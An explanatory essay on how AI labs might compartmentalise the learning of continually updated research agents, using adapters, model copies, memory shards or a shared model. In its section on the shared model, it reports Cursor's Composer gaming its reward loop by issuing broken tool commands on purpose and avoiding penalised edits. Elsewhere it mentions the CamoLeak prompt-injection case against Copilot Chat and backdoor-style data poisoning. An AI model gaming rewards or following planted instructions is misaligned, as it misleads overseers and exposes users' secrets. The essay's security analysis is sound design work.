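# Separate adapters and model copies for each research compartment, or one shared model that keeps learning

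## What choice does a lab face when its AI researchers keep learning?

Compartmentalisation means dividing secret information into separate bodies and giving each person access only to those their job requires. Intelligence agencies and armed forces depend on it, and AI laboratories can use it to protect the methods behind their models. The practice developed around human researchers, but AI systems now do much of the research inside AI laboratories, and some can retain what they learn from the work. A laboratory that keeps its projects apart must therefore choose between keeping each project's learning separate and pooling it all in one model that every project uses.

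Compartments are fairly easy to run with human researchers, because a researcher cleared for one project knows only that project's secrets and can't let slip a technique she has never seen. A model trained on the work of eight projects brings what it learned from all eight into every session, including sessions with someone cleared for only one. File permissions don't help much, because they control who can open a document, and the model has already been trained on the document's contents. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) described this problem in ordinary companies, where access controls "can completely break down" once a language model trained on separately guarded data answers requests from people with different access rights. Fortune (2026) raised it for intelligence agencies, asking what happens if every analyst's AI assistant has all the secrets that analysts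 receive only on a need-to-know basis.

Sharing one model across projects is still attractive because a lesson from one project may help another, and because separate adapters or copies require more training, storage, serving and testing.

### How a model comes to hold a secret

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The base model is the shared trained model a laboratory starts from. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of material, such as the code, experiment logs and discussions of a single project. The weights then usually stay fixed until someone starts another training run. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from October 2026, still describes deployed language models as largely static, with a fixed knowledge cutoff and no way to acquire long-term abilities.

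Continual learning means making lasting updates to a deployed AI system from its own work. The updates can go into the model's weights, through ordinary fine-tuning or more unusual methods, or into stored memory. With stored memory, an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a long task in many steps) writes notes on what it tried and what failed, and agents in later sessions read them. A memory shard is a store of such notes that only one compartment's agents can read and write.

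Working and training are becoming harder to separate. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model diagnosed its failures and edited the weights directly, with no training run. Its own edit made it 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had never seen, and over eight consecutive sessions its accuracy only rose. These sessions used graded problems, which are quite different from open-ended research. But the result matters for secrecy because a training run is a convenient point for review. Somebody has to assemble the data and approve the run, and that person can ask which compartments the data came from. If a model rewrites its weights while it works, there is no such review unless the laboratory adds one.

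### What the laboratory is protecting

In July 2026, the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, published a scheme for guarding this kind of material. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Examples include training recipes, methods for improving a model after its main training, and methods for running a finished model more cheaply. They exclude raw datasets, public knowledge and model weights, but note in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. This matters a good deal once a project's lessons end up in weights.

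Algorithmic insights are valuable, and some of the best are short enough to leak in conversation. By one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that an idea as consequential as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Stealing a model's weights requires moving an enormous file, but a training trick may fit in three sentences, which a chatbot could reveal in an answer of ordinary length.

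Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing insights, in nine categories. They took 38 from an earlier RAND study of securing model weights and added six that matter mainly for ideas, including elicitation (drawing a secret out of someone in friendly conversation), the knowledge that former employees take with them, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their central principle of defence is compartmentalisation, which limits what an attacker gains from any single break-in and reduces the number of people who know everything.

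The scheme is based on expert judgement and a scan of the literature. Twenty specialists contributed to the workshop in May 2025, most of them from security fields; only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. Nobody tested the five resulting security levels against real attackers. The framework estimates what protection a laboratory would need to keep a given insight from a given class of adversary, but the laboratory has to decide which insights are worth protecting.

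Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels by following one request through all of them. A fictional company has a training recipe that saves it a lot of computing power. From level 3 up, the recipe belongs to a compartment codenamed ALPINE. Dr. Chen, who works on data curation in the compartment SUMMIT, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see, and she downloads it to her laptop.

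| Level | Attacker the level should stop | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | She opens the training team's repository and reads the full recipe. |
| 2 | A capable individual with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Her manager asks the training team's lead, who shares a summary. |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | A researcher cleared for ALPINE writes a sanitised summary. It travels through a logged channel and sets off an alert as the first such transfer. |
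| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Two ALPINE staff approve the summary. A hardened system marks her copy and re-encrypts it with SUMMIT's keys. |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion | She doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Two researchers there write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it crosses on removable media under a two-person rule. |

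A sanitised summary is a reviewed statement that passes on a useful conclusion without the secret behind it. Dr. Chen gets one at every level from 2 upwards, and it probably serves her nearly as well as the recipe would. The levels differ in how they enforce the boundaries between compartments. At level 2, the boundaries are a habit that managers keep up. At level 3, the company writes the compartments down, gives each a codeword and a list of authorised people, and enforces the lists through its login systems. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker with full control of SUMMIT's servers still can't read ALPINE's files. At level 5, the most sensitive compartments work in physically separate facilities.

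### Whether a model can belong to a compartment

Three of RAND's rules bear on where a model's learning may go, though all of them need some interpretation.

At level 2, staff must review any use of insight-bearing material as training data, keep the resulting models within the same security boundary as the material, and limit what the models' outputs can reveal. The main worry is a model that outsiders can query. The rule doesn't define "security boundary", and level 2 has no formal compartments, so a lab could draw the boundary around the whole company, train one internal model on everything, and argue that it had complied. That argument is weaker at level 3, because the level 2 rule still applies and the company now has documented internal boundaries.

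At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want the company to reduce or eliminate databases, file systems and services shared by several highly sensitive compartments, because one compromise would reach them all. They don't list models, but a single model that answers questions for every compartment would very likely count as a shared service. At level 5, staff in the top compartments can't have access to other compartments at the same time, and transfers are rare and require formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period.

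The paper says less about AI systems than one might expect. Its chapter on attacks warns that coding assistants and research automation systems may reveal compartmented information to users who lack clearance for it. An appendix explains that an assistant trained on a company's whole codebase, or able to search it, has broader permissions than any individual user, so people can use it to get around the access controls. The appendix cites CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which researchers planted instructions for GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant and extracted source code and passwords from private repositories. CamoLeak exposed what the assistant could look up, so it doesn't settle how much would leak from trained weights. Another entry covers poisoned training data that makes a model copy secrets somewhere less secure when it meets a trigger. The workshop's coding scheme also had categories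 for attacks through autonomous agents and for theft by a misaligned AI, but neither became one of the 44 vectors.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues never treat a model as a member of a compartment, but one can infer from their rules that a model trained on both ALPINE and SUMMIT belongs to both. The reasoning behind the level 5 staff ban supports this inference. One recruited insider with access to two compartments can hand over the secrets of both, and a model trained on both gives the same opportunity to anyone who can question it freely or copy its weights. However, a model differs from an employee in ways that favour the laboratory. Engineers can log everything it produces, filter its answers and restore an earlier version, and it may not retain every secret in its training data. Dual membership is therefore best treated as a cautious default that good evidence about leakage could overturn.

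A labelling rule makes that default precise. Whatever anyone computes from a compartment's data carries that compartment's restrictions until someone reviews it and releases it. The nearest basis is a level 4 measure under which the operating system tags every copy, export and intermediate file derived from a sensitive file. The labelling rule extends the tags to fine-tuned weights, agents' notes, saved training states and test results. Labels accumulate: if a laboratory computes $y$ from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$, then

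$$L(y) = L(x_1) \cup \dots \cup L(x_k),$$

where $L$ is the set of compartments whose restrictions apply. A person with the set of clearances $C$ may use $y$ only if $L(y) \subseteq C$.

A pooled model trained on eight compartments carries eight labels, so only someone cleared for all eight may use it. Under the level 5 staff ban no such person exists, so whether anyone can use the model depends on the release. A security officer can read a one-page summary and judge what it gives away, but nobody can read a weight file that way. Releasing a model trained on secret material therefore means trusting tests of its behaviour.

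A lab already makes this kind of release, formally or not, whenever it lets staff outside the relevant compartments use a base model built with a secret recipe and data mix. But that base model may never have been trained on a description of the recipe, whereas a model fine-tuned on ALPINE's documents has been trained on the recipe itself.

Applied strictly, the rule makes labels spread too far. Dr. Chen's summary arrives in SUMMIT with an ALPINE tag, her next document draws on the summary, and a colleague's plan draws on that document. Before long, half of SUMMIT's files carry an ALPINE tag that protects nothing. A laboratory that uses the rule therefore needs reviewers who remove unnecessary labels as well as systems that apply them.

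### Eight compartments and four arrangements

Suppose a laboratory has eight compartments. ALPINE holds training recipes and SUMMIT holds data curation. The other six hold new architecture designs, inference optimisation (ways of running finished models faster), deployment infrastructure, research prototypes, future research plans, and techniques specific to potentially dangerous capabilities. These six are adapted from the sample boundaries that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest. AI agents work in all eight compartments, and the laboratory wants them to improve with experience. It can arrange this in four basic ways, or combine them.

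It can give each compartment an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that sits on top of a base model. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights come in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ is an $m \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times n$ matrix. The rank $r$ is far smaller than $m$ or $n$, and engineers choose the constant $\alpha$ to set the strength of the update. Training changes only $A$ and $B$ and leaves $W$ frozen, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values by default, so $BA$ is zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model. Some versions divide $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead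 of $r$.

A square matrix with 8,192 rows and columns holds about 67 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter's $A$ and $B$ together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The low rank also limits what an adapter can learn, because the update can change the matrix in at most $r$ independent directions. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* notes that LoRA often falls short of full fine-tuning for this reason, but tends to forget less of what the base model knew.

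The frozen $W$ is useful for compartments because it lets eight adapters share one base model. An ALPINE session adds ALPINE's $BA$ to the base weights, a SUMMIT session adds SUMMIT's, and removing either leaves the base model unchanged. Each adapter carries one label, and the agents' work adds no labels to the base model. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists separate adapters for different permission levels among the existing approaches to access control.

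The laboratory can instead give each compartment a model copy, a full duplicate of the base model, and fine-tune all of the copy's weights. The formula above then no longer constrains the learning, and the compartments need not share any running system, which suits the level 4 aim of few shared resources. Each copy carries one label. However, the laboratory must maintain eight complete models, and improving one does not improve the other seven.

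With memory shards, the model's weights never change. ALPINE's agents and SUMMIT's agents run on the same base model, and whatever they learn goes into their own compartment's notes, past work and saved state. This arrangement fits existing security practice best because much of a shard is ordinary files. The operating system can tag them, a reviewer can read the notes, and an administrator can delete one bad entry without retraining anything. But an agent benefits only from what it retrieves and reads during a session, so it may not pick up skills that a researcher would struggle to put into words.

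The remaining option is one shared model, which the lab updates from the work of all eight compartments and gives to everyone. Moving what several compartments have learned into such a model is called consolidation. Every agent then benefits from every project's experience, and engineers maintain a single system. But the shared model carries all eight labels, so the labelling rule permits it only if somebody can justify releasing it.

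Consolidation is hard to undo, too. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* argues that it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from general capability inside one set of weights without degrading the model. If that is right, a laboratory that starts with separate adapters can still consolidate them later, but one that starts with a shared model and regrets it would probably have to go back to a version from before consolidation and give up what the model has learned since.

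## How does each arrangement turn research work into lasting learning?

Suppose an AI agent in SUMMIT, the data curation compartment, is testing mixes of training data on a small model. Whenever synthetic code makes up more than 30% of the mix, the loss (the error that training should reduce) rises sharply after a few thousand steps and the run fails. The agent lowers the learning rate, which doesn't help, then cuts the synthetic code to 20%, which fixes the problem. This lesson is short enough to state in one sentence and could save another team a week of computing time.

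During the session, the lesson is in the agent's context, the text a model reads before it produces its next words. Models can use this text without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning, but the agent loses its context when the session ends.

Only the session record remains, a log of every command, result and message. Researchers call it a trajectory or a rollout. The lab keeps it in SUMMIT's storage with a SUMMIT label, and people cleared for SUMMIT can read it. It may run to hundreds of pages, mostly about dead ends, so later agents won't get much from it unless something puts it into a more useful form. Each of the four arrangements does this differently.

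| Arrangement | What holds the lesson | Where the lab keeps it | Who can use it or read it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory shard | A note or skill file in plain text | SUMMIT's file store | SUMMIT's agents, when they retrieve it. Its staff can read it directly. |
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights | SUMMIT's storage, and the servers that run the base model during SUMMIT sessions | SUMMIT's agents, in every session. Nobody can read it off the weights. |
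| Model copy | A full set of weights | SUMMIT's own servers | The same people and agents as with an adapter |
| Shared model | A full set of weights trained on the records of all eight compartments | Servers that every compartment uses | Every agent in the laboratory, and perhaps anyone who asks the right question |

### Notes, skill files and retrieval

With a memory shard, the agent ends its session by saving a note like this in SUMMIT's shard: "Loss spikes around step 4,000 when synthetic code is more than 30% of the mix. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help. Training is stable at 20%. I tested this only at 1 billion parameters." The agent might also write a skill file, a set of reusable instructions for a procedure, such as how to check a new data mix before starting a long run. A skill file often comes with a script that does part of the job.

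Three weeks later, another SUMMIT agent starts planning a training run. The software around the model, usually called a harness, assembles the model's context and carries out the model's commands. The harness searches the shard by keyword or by similarity of meaning and copies the best matches into the context. The model reads the note like any other text, and its weights don't change. If an administrator later deletes the note, documents that agents wrote using it may still contain the lesson.

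The note helps only if the first agent notices that the result is worth recording, the search finds the note, and the second agent sees that it applies. If too much near-duplicate text caused the result, the lesson also matters to an agent mixing web pages in twelve languages, but that agent has no reason to search for "synthetic code".

In 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature called dreaming, a scheduled background process that reviews an agent's past sessions, finds recurring errors and successful patterns, and writes them up as playbooks. Alex Albert, Anthropic's research product lead, said the feature doesn't change the model's weights. The agent writes plain-text notes for its later sessions, and people can audit them.

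A model can also get better at using notes. In the post *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram, a company that works on memory for AI agents, calls text memory the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. Engram gave models fixed sets of notes on a synthetic law firm's files, a synthetic retailer's data warehouse and a snapshot of its own workspace, then trained the models by reinforcement learning to answer questions using the notes. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and a trained model still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of edits to the notes. Engram concludes that the models learned general strategies for using notes rather than the contents. That's plausible given how well the gain survived the edits, but the training questions came from the same three workspaces, so the weights may also have absorbed some of the contents.

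How much do agents learn from notes over a long stretch of work? *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from October, is the largest attempt to find out. Its designers describe one step of learning as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $s$ is whatever the harness stores outside them, $e$ is new experience and $U$ is the procedure that updates the two. In the exam $\theta$ stays fixed, so an agent can learn only through $s$, its memories and skill files.

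The exam has 120 tasks, written by more than 50 professionals in fields from chip design to law. Each task is a sequence of five assignments, and the agent must pass each one to unlock the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor core. The agent lists the bug fixes made since, measures how far one bug throws off a counter, adapts the fixes to the old core, prepares a security sign-off, and finally writes a correction notice for customers. The later assignments draw on the earlier findings. A separate evaluation agent checks each submission against a checklist, which averages about 27 items, and the submission must meet every item to pass.

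Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, did best of the 17 systems tested. It passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. With a second attempt after feedback, it passed 47.7% and finished 28 of the 120 ladders. The median pass rate across the 17 systems with two attempts was 62.5% for the first level and 8.3% for completing all five. Stronger models have come out since.

These figures are weaker evidence of learning than the benchmark's name suggests. An agent that passed each level 62.5% of the time, with no help from earlier work, would finish about 9.5% of the ladders, since $0.625^5 \approx 0.095$. The observed median is close to that. But later levels have longer checklists, which could hide substantial learning. A control run that wiped the agent's memory before each task would help separate the effect of learning from that of the longer checklists. The designers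 describe such a run as a separate comparison that would measure what retained knowledge contributes.

The harness made a large difference, though. With two attempts, the same six models averaged 28.2% in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The harness controls what is stored and retrieved, but it also runs the agent's tools, so memory may account for only part of that gap.

### Training on the session record

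With an adapter or a model copy, the lab turns the session record into a change in weights, mostly by one of two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples, each with an input $x$ and a desired output $y$. It adjusts the trainable weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which means making each token of the desired output more probable, given the input and the tokens before it. For the SUMMIT lesson, an example might ask why a run with 35% synthetic code failed and give the explanation as the answer. A single example seldom teaches a fact reliably, so engineers usually have a model restate it in many ways.

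In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the agent's actions more probable if the attempt did better than expected and less probable if it did worse. Here the grader might reward stable runs. After enough attempts, SUMMIT's agents choose less synthetic code, although no training example stated that rule, and they may not be able to explain the choice. A reviewer searching the training data for secrets can find a sentence about synthetic code, but she will have a harder time spotting a lesson that exists only as a pattern of rewards.

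Either method can train an adapter or a full model copy. Either way, the work also leaves behind training examples, scores, and checkpoints (versions of the weights saved at different points in training). All of these carry SUMMIT's label, and the training examples are much easier to read than the weights.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a working version of this loop with an adapter in *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service". An agent works through an ordinary chat interface, and the system saves each session with its score in a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. A second process draws random batches from the buffer, updates a LoRA adapter, and loads the new adapter into the running model, so the agent never has to stop work. The system can use each session for several updates before discarding it, which matters because an agent in a real deployment, unlike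 one in a simulation, gets only one try at each situation.

Fallah and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning methods with in-context learning, which put examples from earlier scenarios into the context and left the weights unchanged. They used 100 scenarios in which an 8-billion-parameter model had to follow a set of complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved.

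| Method | Success on scenarios not yet seen (%) | Forgetting (points) | Final success on all scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2 |
| In-context learning | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

"Forgetting" is the average drop from the best checkpoint score on a group of earlier scenarios to the final checkpoint's score on the same group. SDPO, which learns from written feedback as well as a numerical score, did best by a wide margin. In-context learning did slightly worse than the model that had learned nothing.

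That gap is striking, but it comes from one small model on one adversarial task. Examples carried over from past scenarios are also a weaker form of text memory than distilled, organised notes. The experiment shows that frequent adapter updates can work and that keeping old sessions in the context can fail badly. It didn't compare a frontier model using good notes with the same model after an update.

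Keeping sessions in the buffer for longer improved REINFORCE++ up to a limit of 25 updates. Beyond that, training became unstable because the model differed too much from the version that had produced the data. SDPO remained stable up to 50 updates. The buffer also gives a compartment another store of readable secrets to guard.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on new material can destroy old abilities. Researchers have known about this since 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a neural network uses the same weights for many things, and training changes those weights to reduce the error on new examples without measuring the effect on earlier ones.

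The effect can be large. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general knowledge questions, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. This was a harsh test, since a lab would normally mix many lessons in each batch, but an agent that learns as it works would learn under roughly these conditions.

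*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that fine-tuning on a series of tasks can erode a model's ability to follow instructions, its safety training and its general knowledge. Among models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, larger ones forgot more. Some of the loss is only apparent, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

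The four arrangements differ in how far the damage can spread. Training SUMMIT's adapter leaves the base model unchanged, so it can't hurt ALPINE, but lessons from March can still overwrite SUMMIT's lessons from January. A separate model copy also limits the damage to one compartment, but restoring an earlier checkpoint is the only way to undo it. In a shared model, a month of heavy work in SUMMIT could make the model worse at ALPINE's recipes, and ALPINE's staff may not know why. Notes stay intact unless an agent edits or deletes them, but a useful note can be hard to find among thousands.

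The oldest remedy for forgetting is **replay**, which mixes old data in with the new so that each update also preserves the old abilities. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe in which replaying a small share of the original training data let models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learn new text with almost no loss of performance on the old. But Lin and colleagues point out that the amount to replay keeps growing as a model gains experience, and that modern models go through many stages of training, each with something worth preserving.

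Replay also requires the lab to keep a buffer of sensitive training data. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, and it is a serious one for a lab with compartments. An adapter for SUMMIT needs to replay only SUMMIT's records, but a shared model needs readable examples from all eight compartments for as long as training continues. The lab would then have to guard a file of these examples, which would be more convenient to steal than the model itself. It could delete the records and have the model generate its own replay text, but under the labelling rule, text from a model trained on all eight compartments carries all eight labels.

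**Changing fewer weights.** Lin and colleagues' own remedy was to restrict each update to a small part of the model. In an ordinary transformer, every weight in a feedforward block, one of the model's main components, helps to process every token. They replaced one such block with a memory layer, a table of a million slots from which each token reads only a few dozen at a time. Training every slot that a new fact touched still caused a lot of forgetting, because some slots do general work such as handling grammar. So they scored each slot $i$ by

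$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{|B_i|+1}.$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the model reads the slot when processing the new batch, $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and $B_i$ is the batches in $B$ where it also reads that slot. A slot scores highly if the model reads it often for the new batch but rarely for ordinary text. They trained only the 500 highest-scoring slots for each batch. The model learned at least as many of the new facts, and its score on NaturalQuestions fell by only 11%.

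The technique, called sparse memory fine-tuning, normally needs a model built with memory layers. Goyal and colleagues added three memory layers to an already trained model with half a billion parameters. This damaged the model, so they had to repair it with general training before teaching it anything new. After that, sparse updates again caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning, which made the model worse at mathematics.

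The scoring selects slots by a lesson's content, regardless of which compartment owns the lesson, so ALPINE and SUMMIT could easily change the same ones. Each lesson changes a few hundred known slots, so a lab could log the ones SUMMIT changed and reset them later, but this could also undo ALPINE's changes. Lin and colleagues measured whether old knowledge survived new lessons, so their results don't establish that a lab could cleanly remove a lesson.

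**Learning from the model's own attempts.** Hou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the current model's fresh outputs tends to cause less forgetting than training on text from elsewhere, because the updates change the model's existing behaviour less. This is a reason to train SUMMIT's agents on their own recent work rather than on another compartment's transcripts.

**Periodic consolidation.** Google's "sleep" framework alternates between periods of work and periods in which the model takes in nothing new and reorganises what it has learned. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, start with a model whose blocks update at different speeds. Fast blocks take in recent material, and slow blocks hold what should last. When a fast block is due for an update that could erase what it holds, the model goes through three steps:

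1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small low-rank set of weights, much like a LoRA adapter, to the next slower block. It freezes everything else and trains these new weights until the model, with its fast block updated, behaves as it did before the update.
3. It applies the update and activates the new weights. The fast block now has room for new material.

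In a second phase, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes practice material for itself. The system trains test versions of the model on the most promising pieces, and the model gets a reward when a piece leads to better performance. Unlike Anthropic's feature of the same name, this phase changes the model's weights.

In one experiment, models studied short passages and then answered questions about them without access to the text. Accuracy was 31.9% with no training, 33.4% after plain fine-tuning and 48.9% with the full sleep procedure. Without dreaming, the step in which a model trains on practice material it writes itself, accuracy was 35.7%, so most of the gain came from that material. An earlier method that also trains on self-written material reached 46.7%. In another experiment, a model learned to translate two new languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. In-context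 learning lost most of its gains, while a version with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. Most of the tests used small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

This design could give each compartment its own block of weights, because each sleep puts new lessons into a separate block and leaves the old blocks frozen. During dreaming, however, the system deliberately brings in randomly chosen blocks so that unrelated knowledge might combine into something new. If one block held SUMMIT's lessons and another held ALPINE's, the practice text would draw on both, and so would whatever the model learned from it.

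### One model that learns from everyone's work

In the shared arrangement, a pipeline copies SUMMIT's session record out of its compartment and into a common training set with records from the other seven. The engineers who maintain the pipeline can read all of them. The lab trains the shared model on this set, tests it and releases it to every compartment. The next day, an agent in ALPINE drawing up a recipe for a large run limits synthetic code to 20% of the mix. The agent can't cite a source, and nobody in ALPINE needs to learn that SUMMIT did the experiment.

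Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has run a commercial loop much like this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes how the company retrained its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. In each cycle, Cursor collected billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turned users' reactions into rewards, adjusted all the model's weights, and checked the result against a set of tests. If the new version passed, Cursor released it. The whole process took about five hours, so the company could ship several versions a day.

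In live comparisons, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but a system that can repeat the process several times a day can accumulate many of them.

The model also learned some bad habits from the loop. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. The model learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't count against it. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught both problems and changed the rewards. A research agent could learn similar habits. If the lab rewards stable training runs, an agent might propose only low-risk experiments, and in a shared model that habit would reach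 all eight compartments within hours.

It's unclear whether Cursor still works this way. By early November 2026, the only model in the menu on the company's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, was Grok, from the AI company xAI. Jackson and colleagues had also planned to tailor Composer to particular organisations to improve performance, because coding habits differ between them. That would have moved Cursor some way from one shared model towards separate ones.

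### What the leading laboratories report and what they expect

Public information about the largest labs mostly concerns learning stored as text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that the company's agents didn't learn continuously and ran on fixed weights, which he said made alignment easier because a deployed agent stayed the same. Anthropic's later dreaming feature also left the weights fixed. *Continual Learning Exam* describes both Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as learning through predefined memory and skill workflows, in which the agent has some choice about what to keep. Google has published the sleep framework, but as research on small models.

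Expectations have exceeded progress so far. According to gu-log's February 2026 blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said on the podcast No Priors that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way in 2026". This was one researcher's forecast, and it didn't define "satisfying". It could be said to have come true if agents that keep good notes are enough, but if it requires a widely used model whose weights change as it works, Cursor's loop is almost the only example in public use.

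AI labs' products are a poor guide to what the labs do with the records of their own research agents. A lab can fine-tune an internal model on internal logs using ordinary methods and without customers' consent, and it has good reason to keep quiet about the results. We can be fairly confident that the methods exist and that agents with persistent notes are in everyday use. But it is unclear from public statements whether any frontier lab regularly trains on its own agents' research and, if so, whether it keeps projects separate.

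### Are notes enough?

Researchers disagree about whether agents need weight updates to learn from experience, or whether long contexts and good notes will do.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei was optimistic that models could learn nearly everything they need through their context. He suggested that continual learning might turn out to be unnecessary, although people at Anthropic were working on it. Contexts can now hold much of a project's history, and a model can read in seconds what would take a new employee a week. Much of what people learn in a new job is also facts and procedures that somebody could write down.

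The other side replies that expertise takes more than access to good notes. A researcher with ten years' experience can look at a loss curve and suspect the data before she can say why, and she can build one idea on another without looking each of them up. Models are much worse at handling many interlocking ideas when those ideas appear only in their context than when they have been trained on them. If a model had been trained only on text from a century ago, most people would expect it to do more useful physics after training on modern physics than with ten million tokens of modern physics in its context. A lab's base model may be in a similar position with respect to the lab's accumulated private research.

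The direct comparisons favour weight updates, since in-context learning did badly in both CLaaS and the translation experiment. But both used small models, which are generally worse at using a long context than the models a frontier lab would give its researchers, and neither tested notes that a capable agent had written and curated. Engram's results suggest that the two approaches can be combined, since its models gained from training even when their knowledge of the workspace stayed mostly in text. I think the evidence fits a mixture better than either extreme, with specific findings in notes and broader skill in weights.

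The dispute matters for security in a lab with compartments because text is much easier to divide and delete than model weights. Suppose a security officer discovers that the synthetic-code experiment relied on an ALPINE secret that should never have reached SUMMIT. If the lesson from the experiment is in a note, she can search the shard, delete the file and follow its tags to later documents. If it is in SUMMIT's adapter, the lab can discard the adapter and train a new one from the remaining records, which takes some computing time. If it is in the shared model, she will probably have to argue for a rollback that sets back all eight compartments.

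If notes turn out to be enough, a lab can run one base model with eight shards. It faces the harder choice between adapters, copies and a shared model only for learning that nobody can write down.

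## How well does each arrangement keep one compartment's secrets from another?

The output $y$ of an AI session depends on a short list of things: the base weights $W_0$, any adapter $\Delta$, the notes $N$ that the harness retrieves, the user's request and files $q$, and the random numbers $\rho$ that decide between likely next words. In symbols,

$$y = f(W_0, \Delta, N, q, \rho).$$

If none of these was computed from ALPINE's data, replacing every document in ALPINE would leave $y$ unchanged, so no question can draw ALPINE's data out of the session. The advantage of this isolation by construction is that it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour, so nobody has to test whether the model withholds ALPINE's secrets.

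Adapters, model copies and memory shards can all keep one compartment's data separate from another's. A shared model can't, because its weights come from every compartment's data, so a lab that uses one has to make the model withhold what it has learned.

The argument covers ALPINE's data but not its ideas, since a capable agent in SUMMIT may find the same training trick through its own experiments. A model can also still learn a good deal about a topic that was left out of its training data. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories and left out chosen topics. A model trained without stories about deadlines still did as well on them as a model trained on all the data had done 65% of the way through its training. Most of what makes a deadline story predictable also appears in the other stories, just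 as much of what makes a training recipe work appears in published papers.

### What isolation depends on

The base model has to be free of compartment data. If a lab trains its next base model on its internal code repositories, $W_0$ carries the label of every compartment with code in them, and separate adapters can't undo that. It's also hard to check afterwards what a base model was trained on. When Jayaraman and colleagues tested separate adapters on Reuters articles from the 1990s, they couldn't tell whether the pretrained models had already been trained on the articles. The models predicted the articles badly at first, which suggested that they either hadn't been trained on them or hadn't retained them. A lab knows more about its own base model's training data than outsiders know about Llama's, but only if someone keeps a record of it.

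The system also has to load the right adapter. If a server attaches ALPINE's adapter to a SUMMIT session, the protection fails completely. This is an ordinary software problem that engineers have long experience with. IBM Developer describes a project in which a gateway checks the user's login and works out which domains that user may see before routing the request to an adapter. Engineers can log and test each of those decisions.

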